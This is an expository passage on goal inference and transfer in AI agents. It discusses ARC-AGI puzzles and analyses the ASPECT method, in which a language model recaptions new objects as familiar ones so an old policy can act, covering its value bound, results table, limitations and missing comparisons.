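Tasks such as naming capitals let a model rely on facts and word pairs from its training data. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI, largely prevents this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to produce the "after" grid for a new "before" grid. This resembles giving a goal by analogy, with a grid in place of the room. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format and made the puzzles harder.

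Suppose one pair shows a blue bar growing from three cells to five in a grid five cells wide. The rule could be "add two cells" or "extend the bar to the edge". A second pair with a wider grid would show which rule is right. The solver can also test a proposed rule on every pair it has before it answers. But with a single drawer example, "open fully" and "move by 0.3" both pass that test.

A puzzle's designer has a definite rule in mind and chooses example pairs from which a solver should be able to recover it. A high score therefore shows that a system can find the rule when the examples are good enough. Even a perfect score wouldn't show which goal the system would infer from a careless example, or whether it would notice that it should ask for clarification.

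### Redescribing a scene in familiar terms

A language model can also help an agent that has learned only one task. In Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana's *ASPECT* (2026), the agent has learned to pick up a blue box and avoid a green ball, and now has to pick up a yellow toy duck. The system makes the duck look like a blue box to the agent. It works as follows:

1. During the original training, the researchers collect images and captions of what is in them.
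2. They train a variational autoencoder to redraw each image from a compressed code and the caption. A second network tries to recover the caption from the code, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The code should then record the layout of the scene but not what the objects are.
3. In the new task, the system captions the current scene, for example "a yellow duckie to the left and a green ball to the right".
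4. A language model receives this caption, the old task, the new task and a description of the environment. It changes "yellow duckie" to "blue box" and leaves the positions as they are.
5. The decoder draws the scene from the new caption and the original layout code.
6. The old policy chooses an action for this imagined scene, and the agent performs it in the real one.

If the blue box is also present and the agent now has to avoid it, the language model redescribes the box as a green ball, because otherwise the imagined scene would contain two blue boxes.

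This is an MDP homomorphism from the new task to the old one, with object identities replaced and actions left unchanged. It therefore can't match two drawers that slide in different directions. Palattuparambil and colleagues bound the loss in value when the imagined scene differs from the ideal one by at most ε:

loss ≤ 2LQε / (1 − γ)

Here L limits how fast the policy's action probabilities can change with the scene, and Q is the largest possible value of an action. Suppose the errors change those probabilities by at most 1%, so that Lε = 0.01. With Q = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2, but values between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. So the bound doesn't guarantee much, and support for the method has to come from the experiments.

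Palattuparambil and colleagues tested ASPECT in a flat grid world, a 3D room seen from the agent's viewpoint, and a simulation with fragile objects. The language models were Grok-4.1-fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the number of successes out of ten, averaged over five training runs. Brief retraining means 10,000 to 50,000 additional steps on the new task, depending on the environment.

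| Test | Old policy | Brief retraining | Full retraining | ASPECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New object, 3D room | 2.8 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| New object, grid | 0.0 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Fragile objects | 2.8 | 6.6 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Old target to be avoided, 3D room | 2.8 | 5.6 | 9.8 | 8.4 |
| Old target to be avoided, grid | 0.0 | 3.4 | 9.8 | 9.0 |

ASPECT, without any practice on the new task, came close to full retraining in several tests. Its lead over brief retraining was within the noise for the new object in the 3D room, but larger in the other tests. When the old target became something to avoid, the old policy still picked it up 8.2 times in the 3D room and 7.2 times in the grid, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 times for ASPECT. With new walls and floors as well as a new object, ASPECT scored 8.8 in both environments.

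The fragile objects require a less obvious match. The agent had learned to lift a light circle and a heavy square, and now faced a heavy circle and a light square. If it matched them by shape, it would lift the light square with the force for a heavy object and probably break it. It needed to match them by weight, which determines the right force. ASPECT broke 0.4 objects on average, compared with 4.6 for the old policy, so the language model, which was given a text description of how the objects behave, seems to have matched them by weight.

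When ASPECT redraws a scene with an object very close to the camera, the new image can be distorted, and occasionally the substituted object is missing. The language model can also choose the wrong substitute, and the old policy may then competently pursue the wrong object.

### What the language model contributes

In ASPECT, a person tells the agent its new task in words, "pick up the yellow duck and avoid the green ball". Like Carbonell's traveller, the agent knows its goal and borrows a way of reaching it. The language model has to work out which familiar object should stand in for each new one, but it doesn't have to infer the goal from an example.

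It also gets a lot of help. The researchers write the captions by filling a template with the simulator's data on each object's type and position. In one set of tests, a vision-language model captioned the 3D room instead, and ASPECT scored between 8.4 and 8.6. But that model also received the simulator's data, and the researchers had stronger models rewrite inaccurate captions or removed the errors afterwards. They also explain the approach in the language model's instructions, with the example of imagining a green ball as red.

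A simple program could also adapt the caption for the duck task by replacing the blue box's name with the duck's, since the old and new tasks name these objects. Palattuparambil and colleagues don't compare ASPECT with such a program. They also leave out their own earlier method, which relied on fixed substitutions, because it can't represent unseen objects. The results therefore show that the whole system works, but not how much of its success depends on the language model's ability to find analogies.

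Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, argue that a claim about language's role in an agent needs a comparison that tests language specifically, because a better success rate can also come from better perception, more data or a better controller. Of the 105 papers they reviewed, 85 include such a comparison for at least one claim. They also warn that checks against a simulator's own data can't establish that a system is robust in the real world.

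An experimenter could test goal inference by removing the stated task and giving the language model captions of an example's start and end. The captions would have to be neutral between possible goals, because the person or vision model writing them could otherwise settle the ambiguity before the language model receives them. For example, "the handle moved from 0.2 to 0.5" suggests that the goal is to move the handle a set distance, while "the drawer is now fully open" suggests that the goal is to open the drawer fully, which requires a larger movement if the drawer slides out further.

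Robots can take an example episode in place of a caption, but the strongest results come from systems trained specifically to do this. HOST, for example, learned from matched episodes which differences between an example and its own scene to ignore. Its success therefore doesn't show that general pretraining would have been enough.
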